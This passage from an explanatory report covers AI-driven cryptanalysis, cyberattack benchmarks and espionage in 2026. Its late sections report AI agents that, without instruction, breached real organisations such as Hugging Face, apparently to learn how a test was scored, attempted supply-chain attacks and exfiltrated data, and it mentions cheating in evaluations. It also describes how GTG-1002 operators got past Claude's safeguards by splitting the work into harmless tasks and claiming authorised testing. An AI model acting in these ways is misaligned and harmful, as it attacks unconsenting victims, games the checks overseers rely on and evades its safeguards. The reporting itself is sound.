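Each such block has size n, which is 256 in ML-KEM. The full table A has k × k blocks, where the rank k is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level. At k = 2, A has 262,144 entries, but 1,024 numbers determine all of them. Fast methods for multiplying polynomials also greatly reduce the computer's work.

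Messages are also shorter, though still long by older standards. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 with a modern elliptic-curve method, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). FrodoKEM, a scheme based on unstructured lattices, needs about 31,000 bytes at the same security level as the middle version of ML-KEM.

However, an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. HAWK's lattice came from polynomials of this type, and the attack on it used one of their symmetries.

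### Anthropic's algorithm

The best earlier attacks on these lattices take exponential time, so doubling n roughly doubles the exponent. Anthropic's algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), ignoring lesser factors. Here poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k, so it stays the same as long as k does. CIRG's 21 members, who work at universities and companies, had come together only that month.

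Here c stands for poly(k), and logarithms are base 2. At n = 256 the logarithm is 8, so the attack takes 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. At n = 512 the logarithm is 9, and the attack takes 2^(81c) steps. In the table, E is the exponent of the earlier attacks at n = 256.

| n | New algorithm | Earlier attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^(64c) | 2^E |
| 512 | 2^(81c) | 2^(2E) |
| 1,024 | 2^(100c) | 2^(4E) |
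| 4,096 | 2^(144c) | 2^(16E) |
| 8,192 | 2^(169c) | 2^(32E) |

Whatever c and E are, the new algorithm needs fewer operations than the old attacks once n is large enough, but n may have to be very large. Suppose that E is 128, about the strength intended for the smallest ML-KEM, and c is 16. At n = 256, the new algorithm needs 2^1024 operations and the old attacks need 2^128. At n = 4,096, the old attacks still need fewer, 2^2048 compared with 2^2304. The new algorithm needs fewer by n = 8,192, where the blocks are 32 times as large as in the standards.

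These values of c and E are only illustrative, and the real crossover is probably farther away. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives this figure as a number of qubits, but CIRG counts operations. Each quantum operation also takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

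The more secure versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't help the algorithm either, because they keep n at 256 and raise k, which makes c larger. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from k = 2 to k = 4 would quadruple the new algorithm's exponent but only double that of the earlier attacks.

### How much confidence the result removes

Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The reviewers had two weeks, and they used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published a version of the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Researchers tested the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can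 do that with this algorithm. Keegan Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, says in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that findings like this are hard to verify because the machines they need don't exist.

Some of the reviewers have a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the group, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. But Anthropic, which would gain more attention from a stronger attack, reached the same conclusion and said it had tried and failed to extend the method to widely deployed schemes.

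Experts agree less about what comes next. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will make real systems easier to break. Lyubashevsky also expects improvements but considers the gap very large. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, called the hidden constants galactic but added that "history points to large constants melting", according to The Block. The standards would lose security only if someone cut the exponent from more than 1,000 to near the 128 of the earlier attacks. That would be a larger reduction than any in the attacks on HAWK and AES, though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

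Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes. That seems about right. Until November, cryptographers could point out that years of work on the extra structure had produced no large asymptotic gain for a quantum attacker on this type of problem, but that is no longer true.

The other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices. Much of the theory in this field consists of reductions, which are proofs that a method for solving one problem could be used to solve another. If the second problem is hard, so is the first. MeriTalk reports that the papers contain results of this kind and better estimates of how well existing techniques work. Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured schemes, and no better attack by ordinary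 computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, another member of the group, concluded that unstructured designs now look more secure, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much work they put into each, because a failed search for weaknesses is more reassuring when more effort went into it.

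### OpenAI and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, on 26 October, OpenAI had announced that an internal AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off", each involving at most three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Better methods exist, but roughly speaking the hypothesis is that the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. A method that took 2^(0.1n) steps would be compatible with it, but one that took 2^(√n) steps would disprove it.

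OpenAI's algorithm counts all the settings that work, which also shows whether any exist. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the claimed exponent as a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent grows more slowly than n and the hypothesis is false.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it equals 1 at 65,536 switches, so the algorithm is no faster there than trying everything. At 2^64 switches it is still 0.75. OpenAI's Lean version proves a weaker bound, in which log log n is squared. On the same assumptions, that bound is consistently better than trying everything only after n passes 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The actual constant may be smaller or larger. OpenAI hasn't claimed that the algorithm is useful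 on real puzzles.

A machine-checked proof is strong evidence if its definitions match the usual meaning of 3-SAT and running time, which somebody has to check by hand. On 27 October, Popular AI reported that independent review was still under way. Its writer had read the documentation but not rebuilt the proof. CIRG's statement of 30 November refers to "OpenAI's refutation" without qualification, which suggests that leading cryptographers accept it, though the statement was about something else.

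Other researchers have since used the result to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. In general, a faster 3-SAT method can be applied to another problem by rewriting that problem as a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. CIRG mentions these attacks only in a footnote distinguishing them from Anthropic's algorithm, where it calls them "slightly subexponential". It does not estimate how much computation they would need at real key sizes, so they have had much less public scrutiny than Anthropic's algorithm. If their advantage grows as slowly with problem size as that of the 3-SAT algorithm, they will help only at key sizes that nobody uses.

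Neither company's result breaks deployed encryption. Anthropic's algorithm leaves ML-KEM's security level unchanged because, at the sizes in use, it needs far more computation than earlier attacks. That level does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers use to argue that certain problems cannot have fast solutions. Disproving the hypothesis removes some of those arguments but does not provide fast solutions. It also does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anthropic's algorithm does not affect RSA, elliptic curves or AES, which protected most traffic at the time.

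### Four days of rumours

Few people knew any of this on the last weekend of November. According to NPR, researchers had begun to hear of the lattice result after a mid-November workshop at MIT. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", and said it would not endanger deployed systems. The next day the Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back findings that might upend internet security. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's new website, which didn't explain the group's purpose. Elon Musk repeated a rumour that AI researchers had broken RSA-2048. By Monday two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and officials. Anthropic published the papers that night.

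Critics complained mainly about Anthropic's silence. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to outsiders like him to say that cryptocurrencies were safe. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the whole thing a nothingburger. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said in Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* that Anthropic had let speculation build for weeks and fuelled false reports.

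Weis replied that the review group was independent of Anthropic and that his post hadn't been an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist, defended the research, telling NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography because only such attempts would make anyone trust it more. He added that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

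Vaikuntanathan is right about the research, but that doesn't answer Kobeissi's complaint. Two weeks of private review was a sensible precaution, and some leak was likely with so many people involved. Once the rumours started, Anthropic could have said in one sentence that deployed encryption was unaffected, as Aaronson already had, without revealing the result. Mumtaz's version is weaker, because a large theoretical advance against the mathematics of two new standards is significant even with no immediate use, and two days later the government gave people a better reason to worry.

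### The warnings of 2 December

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA issued one statement alone and another with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Both statements said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Neither named the companies or the cryptography.

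In its own, more alarming statement, NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that operators should isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once.

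In the joint statement, the three agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They reached this assessment with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.) But they expected the same capabilities to spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, so they wanted faster upgrades.

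The two statements don't contradict each other. The agencies ruled out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but there could still be one that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but a few years away. The statements also address different readers. A bank customer's session is worth little to anyone in ten years, whereas a military network carries messages that must stay secret for decades. An adversary may already have recorded those messages, so a weakness that nobody can exploit until 2030 is already a problem for the network.

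Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on defence, responded more calmly. It had already said that Anthropic's papers did not threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because the attack needs resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". On 3 December its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the American advisory reinforced the importance of NCSC's existing timetable. Unlike NSA, he did not ask anyone to go faster than planned. He wanted organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to the timetable and most others to take a measured approach.

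The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence agency, gave a more specific warning. It told government bodies, infrastructure operators and large companies that the most advanced AI models could now find weaknesses in some traditional public-key algorithms. It wanted them to move faster than they had planned, according to Tin Tức's *Australia đẩy mạnh 'lá chắn' chống AI bẻ khóa*.

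Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a joint statement strongly supporting the US guidance and urging organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, as ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reports. Anthropic signed it in the same week that it lowered its confidence in the lattices behind two of those standards. Staying with RSA and elliptic curves would still be worse, because a quantum computer far smaller than Anthropic's lattice attack requires could break them.

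### Which encryption was affected

A US official told the Wall Street Journal that NSA's warning concerned a different cryptographic discovery from the one Anthropic had just published (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, as carried by Hindustan Times). The official would not say which companies had disclosed it. This fits NSA's call for everyone to switch to ML-KEM, which would make little sense if the discovery were a serious flaw in ML-KEM.

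Most of the clues point to elliptic curves. NBC News, citing one unnamed person, reported that unreleased research by OpenAI and Anthropic had sharply shortened the time until attackers could break two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519. The person said RSA was not affected. Neither company has confirmed the report, which the aggregator HeadTopics summarizes in *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. Both curves use numbers of about 256 bits, and the best published attack using ordinary computers takes about 2^128 operations.

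Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, also inferred from NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The agency told operators to find and remove several methods, some of which protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. It allowed larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

The guidance is weaker evidence than it seems. NSA didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, and Matishak and Martin note that the agency had never approved any of them for national security systems. Its older list of approved algorithms already required 3,072-bit RSA and a 384-bit curve, so an official repeating existing policy would have drawn the line in the same place. The timing is harder to explain as a repetition of existing policy, and Valsorda told the Journal that such a statement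 from NSA was "not business as usual".

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been briefed and called the matter a big deal. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which conflicts with what NBC's source said. He may have been simplifying, since organisations have to replace both anyway. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at NSA, described the warning as a strategic call to arms, not a tactical emergency.

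It is also unclear from the public reports whether the attack needs a quantum computer. If it only reduces the number of qubits needed to break a 256-bit curve, attackers would still have to wait for the hardware, though not as long. If it works on ordinary computers, it could expose today's traffic and any past traffic an adversary has stored. The discoverers could easily demonstrate such an attack by publishing the private key for someone else's test public key, but nobody has done so. There is good evidence that the companies found something that worried NSA, fairly weak evidence that it concerns 256-bit curves, and no public evidence that anyone can use it to read traffic.

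Keeping the details private gives organisations time to replace the weak algorithms before attackers learn how to exploit them, but it also makes the companies' computers a target. A foreign intelligence service that stole the unpublished work could start trying to decrypt the messages it has stored without discovering the methods itself. Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies now need to protect their models like national security assets.

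## Reading protected messages without breaking the cipher

An intelligence service seldom needs a new mathematical attack on the cipher to read someone's messages, whatever prompted the NSA's warning in December. It is usually much easier to find a mistake in the program that runs AES, measure how much power the encrypting chip draws, steal the key, or take over the computer where the radar officer types the report. People were doing all four long before AI could help.

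### Mistakes in the code

Most programmers use a library, a shared collection of code that others maintain, rather than write their own encryption. OpenSSL is one of the most common. The security company AISLE (2026) says that more than 95% of IT organisations have it somewhere in their systems. Its source code is public, so an attacker can search it for flaws for as long as he likes. He needs a flaw that gets him something useful, and a way to send data to a program that contains it.

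AISLE has an AI system that searches for such flaws. The company's Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, credits it with three of the four flaws that OpenSSL fixed in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of seven in April. That makes 20 out of 23. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.)

OpenSSL rated one of January's twelve flaws as high severity. A vulnerable program copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, and AISLE says this could have let an attacker run their own code on the machine. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* lists most of the others as low-severity faults, many of which crash a program or use up its memory. Two of them show how encryption can fail even when the mathematics is sound. One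 OpenSSL tool, when asked to sign a very large file with ML-DSA, signed only the first 16 megabytes and reported success, so anyone could have changed the rest without invalidating the signature. Another flaw could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted when a program used a particular mode of AES in an unusual way.

A model can read all of a large program, including old and dull parts that human reviewers skip. Two of the January flaws date back to a 2015 version of OpenSSL. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview also found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, all of them programming errors. Most of the full-strength breaks in the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues also exploited bugs in the code.

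OpenSSL is safer than these numbers suggest, because most of the flaws would not let an eavesdropper read anything. AISLE sells the system that found them, but OpenSSL's maintainers decide which reports are genuine, so the count doesn't depend only on the company's word. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier agrees with AISLE that the January release is an example of AI security research that works. Fort says AISLE and Anthropic independently found the same April flaw, in code that runs AES on some processors. This is more worrying, because a foreign service with a similar model could have found it too and would have had no reason to report it.

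### Power traces

Even a program without mistakes runs on a physical chip, and the power the chip draws varies slightly with the numbers it handles. An attacker with a probe can record these changes as a power trace and use it to work out the secret. Chips also leak information through electromagnetic radiation, light and sound, according to *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019).

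In the older attacks, the attacker records many traces from the target and looks for correlations with his guesses about the key. In a profiling attack, he first gets a similar device, runs it with keys he knows, and learns what each value looks like in a trace. Neural networks are good at this because they can learn which of the thousands of points in a trace matter, without anyone selecting them by hand.

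Such an attacker has several possible targets in ML-KEM. One is the polynomial multiplication, which the software splits into 128 small multiplications. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) explains that each of these handles secret values in a short run of instructions that is easy to locate in a trace. Another target is the 256-bit random secret from which the two sites derive their AES key.

The usual defence is masking, in which the chip splits each secret bit into random shares that reveal the bit only when combined. To store a 1 in two shares, it might use 0 and 1 one time and 1 and 0 the next, so neither share reveals anything alone. *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste* (Dubrova, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on software that runs Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, with up to six shares per bit.

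They targeted a step late in decryption. After recovering the 256-bit secret, the receiving chip encrypts it again to check that the sender followed the rules. The software handles the bits one at a time and briefly turns each share into a row of 0s or a row of 1s, which draw measurably different amounts of power. The network receives a stretch of the trace covering all the shares of one bit and outputs the probability that the bit is 1.

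Training is difficult with six shares because no single share has any relation to the answer. The researchers started with a network trained on two shares, copied its weights into a larger network for three, trained that, and continued up to six. The networks recovered individual bits correctly more than 99% of the time. At exactly 99%, an attacker would recover all 256 bits in only about 8% of attempts, but the attacker can make the chip process the same ciphertext several times and combine the predictions.

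The researchers did this in a laboratory, with physical access to the device. They ran the software on a Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, on a board made for measuring power. They could choose what it decrypted and train on traces whose secrets they knew. A real attacker has to train on one device and attack another, and small differences between chips of the same model can ruin the predictions. The 2019 paper on cross-device attacks mentions an earlier test on RSA that took all its data from three smart cards. Designers can also make the traces harder to interpret by shuffling the order of operations or adding dummy ones, and *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) cites work on both.

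This attack threatens equipment that an enemy can capture or get close to, such as a smart card or a field radio. It doesn't lower ML-KEM's security level. AI has made it easier to defeat masking, a protection that designers had relied on, but the attacker still needs physical access.

### Stolen keys

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials. When someone logs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. The stolen key was a private key that Microsoft used to sign these tokens, so the group could issue its own and open mailboxes without a password and without breaking a cipher or a signature scheme.

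The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier, but a separate programming error made government mail systems accept it too. Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs than most customers had.

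There is no public evidence that the group used AI, but an agent would have been useful for the search. Organisations leave passwords and keys in old backups, configuration files and chat messages, and an agent can read thousands of these in an afternoon and try any credentials it finds. In the simulated networks of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers used credentials such as passwords every time they successfully moved from one machine to the next.

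The best protection is to keep the key in a hardware module that signs data but never releases the key. An intruder may still be able to use the module, but only while he has access. Replacing keys often limits the damage further.

### Whole intrusions

An attacker who controls the officer's computer can read the report before the encryption software receives it. Reaching that computer usually takes many steps. The attacker breaks into one machine, finds a password, moves to a second machine, and repeats this until he reaches the one he wants. AI agents have been able to do many of these steps separately for some time, but they used to lose track before completing the whole sequence.

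To measure this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

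| Published (2026) | Model | Average steps out of 32 | Completed, out of 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| July, updated August | Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

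The May completions come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The July and August figures come from a test AISI ran jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

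GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. They score lower, but their developers can't monitor or withdraw them once people have copies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. These models are also cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model that doesn't get as far.

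AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks, by estimating the longest task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and the test has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it can no longer measure them properly.

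These tests have flaws besides running out of hard tasks. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may have come from shortcuts. A larger problem is that nobody defends the simulated networks. "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path to the end. AISI concludes only that the models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have access.

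### Networks with defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested the effect of adding AI defenders. On undefended networks of up to 30 machines, AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. When AI agents defended the networks, attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time. In a simulated military intelligence network, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines during a 48-minute test. In a simulated company network, it reduced the number of machines lost by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. The defenders did well only where they had good monitoring, and they made some of the same security mistakes as human teams.

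Agents also risk being detected. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested frontier models in more realistic networks, where they completed a fair share of the attacks but missed less obvious ways in, performed differently from one run to the next, and walked into honeypots (fake systems set up to catch intruders). A criminal who attacks a thousand companies can tolerate these failures, but for an intelligence service that wants to read one ministry's messages for years, a single alarm may end the operation.

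Both papers rely on simulations, and the advantage that AI defenders had in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* may shrink as the attacking models improve. Still, the results suggest that an agent that scores well on undefended networks could do far less to a closely monitored one.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Real attackers can use an agent that still needs human help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude that September against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributes the group with high confidence to the Chinese state.

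Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. It explored networks, wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to go from exploring to breaking in. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model that it was doing authorised security testing. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software.

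The model also produced false results, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret, so the operators had to check its output. Outside experts complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to verify its account, and the 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate.

Even so, the campaign took place seven months before any model completed "The Last Ones", so a group with human operators could get useful work out of models that still failed at whole intrusions. For espionage, the share of the work that AI can do probably matters more than whether it can do all of it, because handing part of the work to AI lets a service with a fixed number of skilled hackers pursue many more targets.

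### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical", which it had not given to any model before. Under the company's rules, a model gets this rating if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

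OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and could step in for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the attack let Astra run commands on the computer itself after the browser opened a file. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

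Irregular, an outside company, got more mixed results when it tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. On a set of smaller exercises, it succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection.

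The two sets of results are hard to reconcile without knowing which products the testers used, and OpenAI is keeping the names secret while the makers fix the flaws. OpenAI's own expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system, so the claim about "many" well-protected systems depends partly on judgement. The rating is reasonable as a precaution, but it doesn't mean that Astra can break into any system.

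OpenAI applies safeguards for ordinary users and gives only selected testers the full cyber capabilities. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on prompts designed to bypass refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters, but a state that stole the model's files could run it without them.

### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI developers and testers discovered that their agents had attacked real organisations without being told to. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on writing exploits broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests,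 as Anadolu Agency reported.

On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. CyberScoop reports that the models involved included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that AISI described the activity as sustained, potentially harmful and directed at real people. AISI later looked into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as testers often do to measure a model's full ability.

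In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, and there is no public evidence that any of these agents reached classified networks or read encrypted messages. But the incidents resolve one doubt about the simulations, because agents got into real organisations that had never agreed to take part.

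It is less clear whether developers have fixed the problem, because a model that behaves well in a copy of one incident can still behave badly in a different setting. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Later that month, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

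### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code and the passwords, and they can test their own systems without having to avoid setting off alarms. AISLE wrote the fixes for half of the flaws it found in OpenSSL. Astra drafted reports and patches for the flaws it had exploited. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI let frontier models search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes.

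Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it because it involves more people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. AI can write the fix quickly, but every user, including hospitals and ministries, still has to install it. Anthropic says that models already find so many bugs that the people who sort, confirm and fix them struggle to keep up.

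Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The ExploitBench benchmark measures how well models can use that information. Models get 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patches, and have to produce working attacks. In the July tests, the most capable models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. By September Astra had a perfect score. It had probably seen some of these flaws in training, but on 20 newer ones it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone waits a month to install an update, an attacker with such a model has plenty of time to exploit the flaw.

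For now, the companies that own the best models can decide who uses them. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind those models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Browsers can be fixed in that time, since they usually install updates automatically within days. Encryption equipment at a radar station or on the networks that carry nuclear orders may take longer, because engineers must test and approve each change before anyone installs it. If the weakness is in the chip, as with some power leaks, they may have to replace the equipment.

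## How intelligence agencies use AI

An agency that can read a country's messages still has to find the few that matter. When intelligence officials discuss AI in public, they mostly talk about using it for this sorting, and they say very little about how well it works.

### Copying and filtering

Suppose a foreign signals-intelligence agency has tapped the cable that carries the radar station's traffic. The same cable carries the officers' private calls, the canteen's orders and millions of messages between people with no connection to the station.

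In targeted collection, an agency keeps only the traffic to or from chosen selectors, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In bulk collection, it copies everything and searches later. NSA does both, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains. Under a law called Section 702, it had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025. A presidential order also lets it collect abroad without naming a target, and one NSA programme stored almost every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas for 30 days. Little is publicly known about AI's role in collection, so the civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) was asking for NSA's records. It thinks the agency may use AI to select new surveillance targets.

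Most of what an intelligence agency copies is useless to it. Older filters look for exact words or numbers, while a machine-learning filter learns from examples. A person sorts a sample of documents into relevant and irrelevant, and the program learns to sort the rest. NSA researchers have explored this kind of sorting, according to GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*. A language model can also match meaning, so a search for messages about radar faults might find one that says "the old lady has gone blind again".

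No filter can distinguish the station's encrypted report from noise. The agency can try to read it by using a stolen key or exploiting a mistake in the station's software, or it can store the report in the hope of reading it later. AI could help with the first two, but no agency has publicly described using it to read an encrypted message in either way.

### Traffic analysis

Encryption usually doesn't hide who is communicating with whom, when and how much. Analysts can draw conclusions from this without reading the content, a method called traffic analysis. Say a station normally sends headquarters 20 short messages a day. One Monday it sends 90, exchanges messages with a second station for the first time, and goes silent at midnight. An analyst who can't read any of the messages may still suspect that the two stations now share a commander and are preparing for something. British codebreakers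 used such methods in the Second World War to work out how German forces were organised.

A person can follow a few stations like this, but a program can learn the normal pattern for every address on the cable and flag any departures. In 2018 Payap Sirinam and colleagues trained a neural network on Tor traffic, using only the direction of each packet. It correctly identified which of 95 websites someone was visiting about 98% of the time. The task is harder when the person could be visiting any site on the internet.

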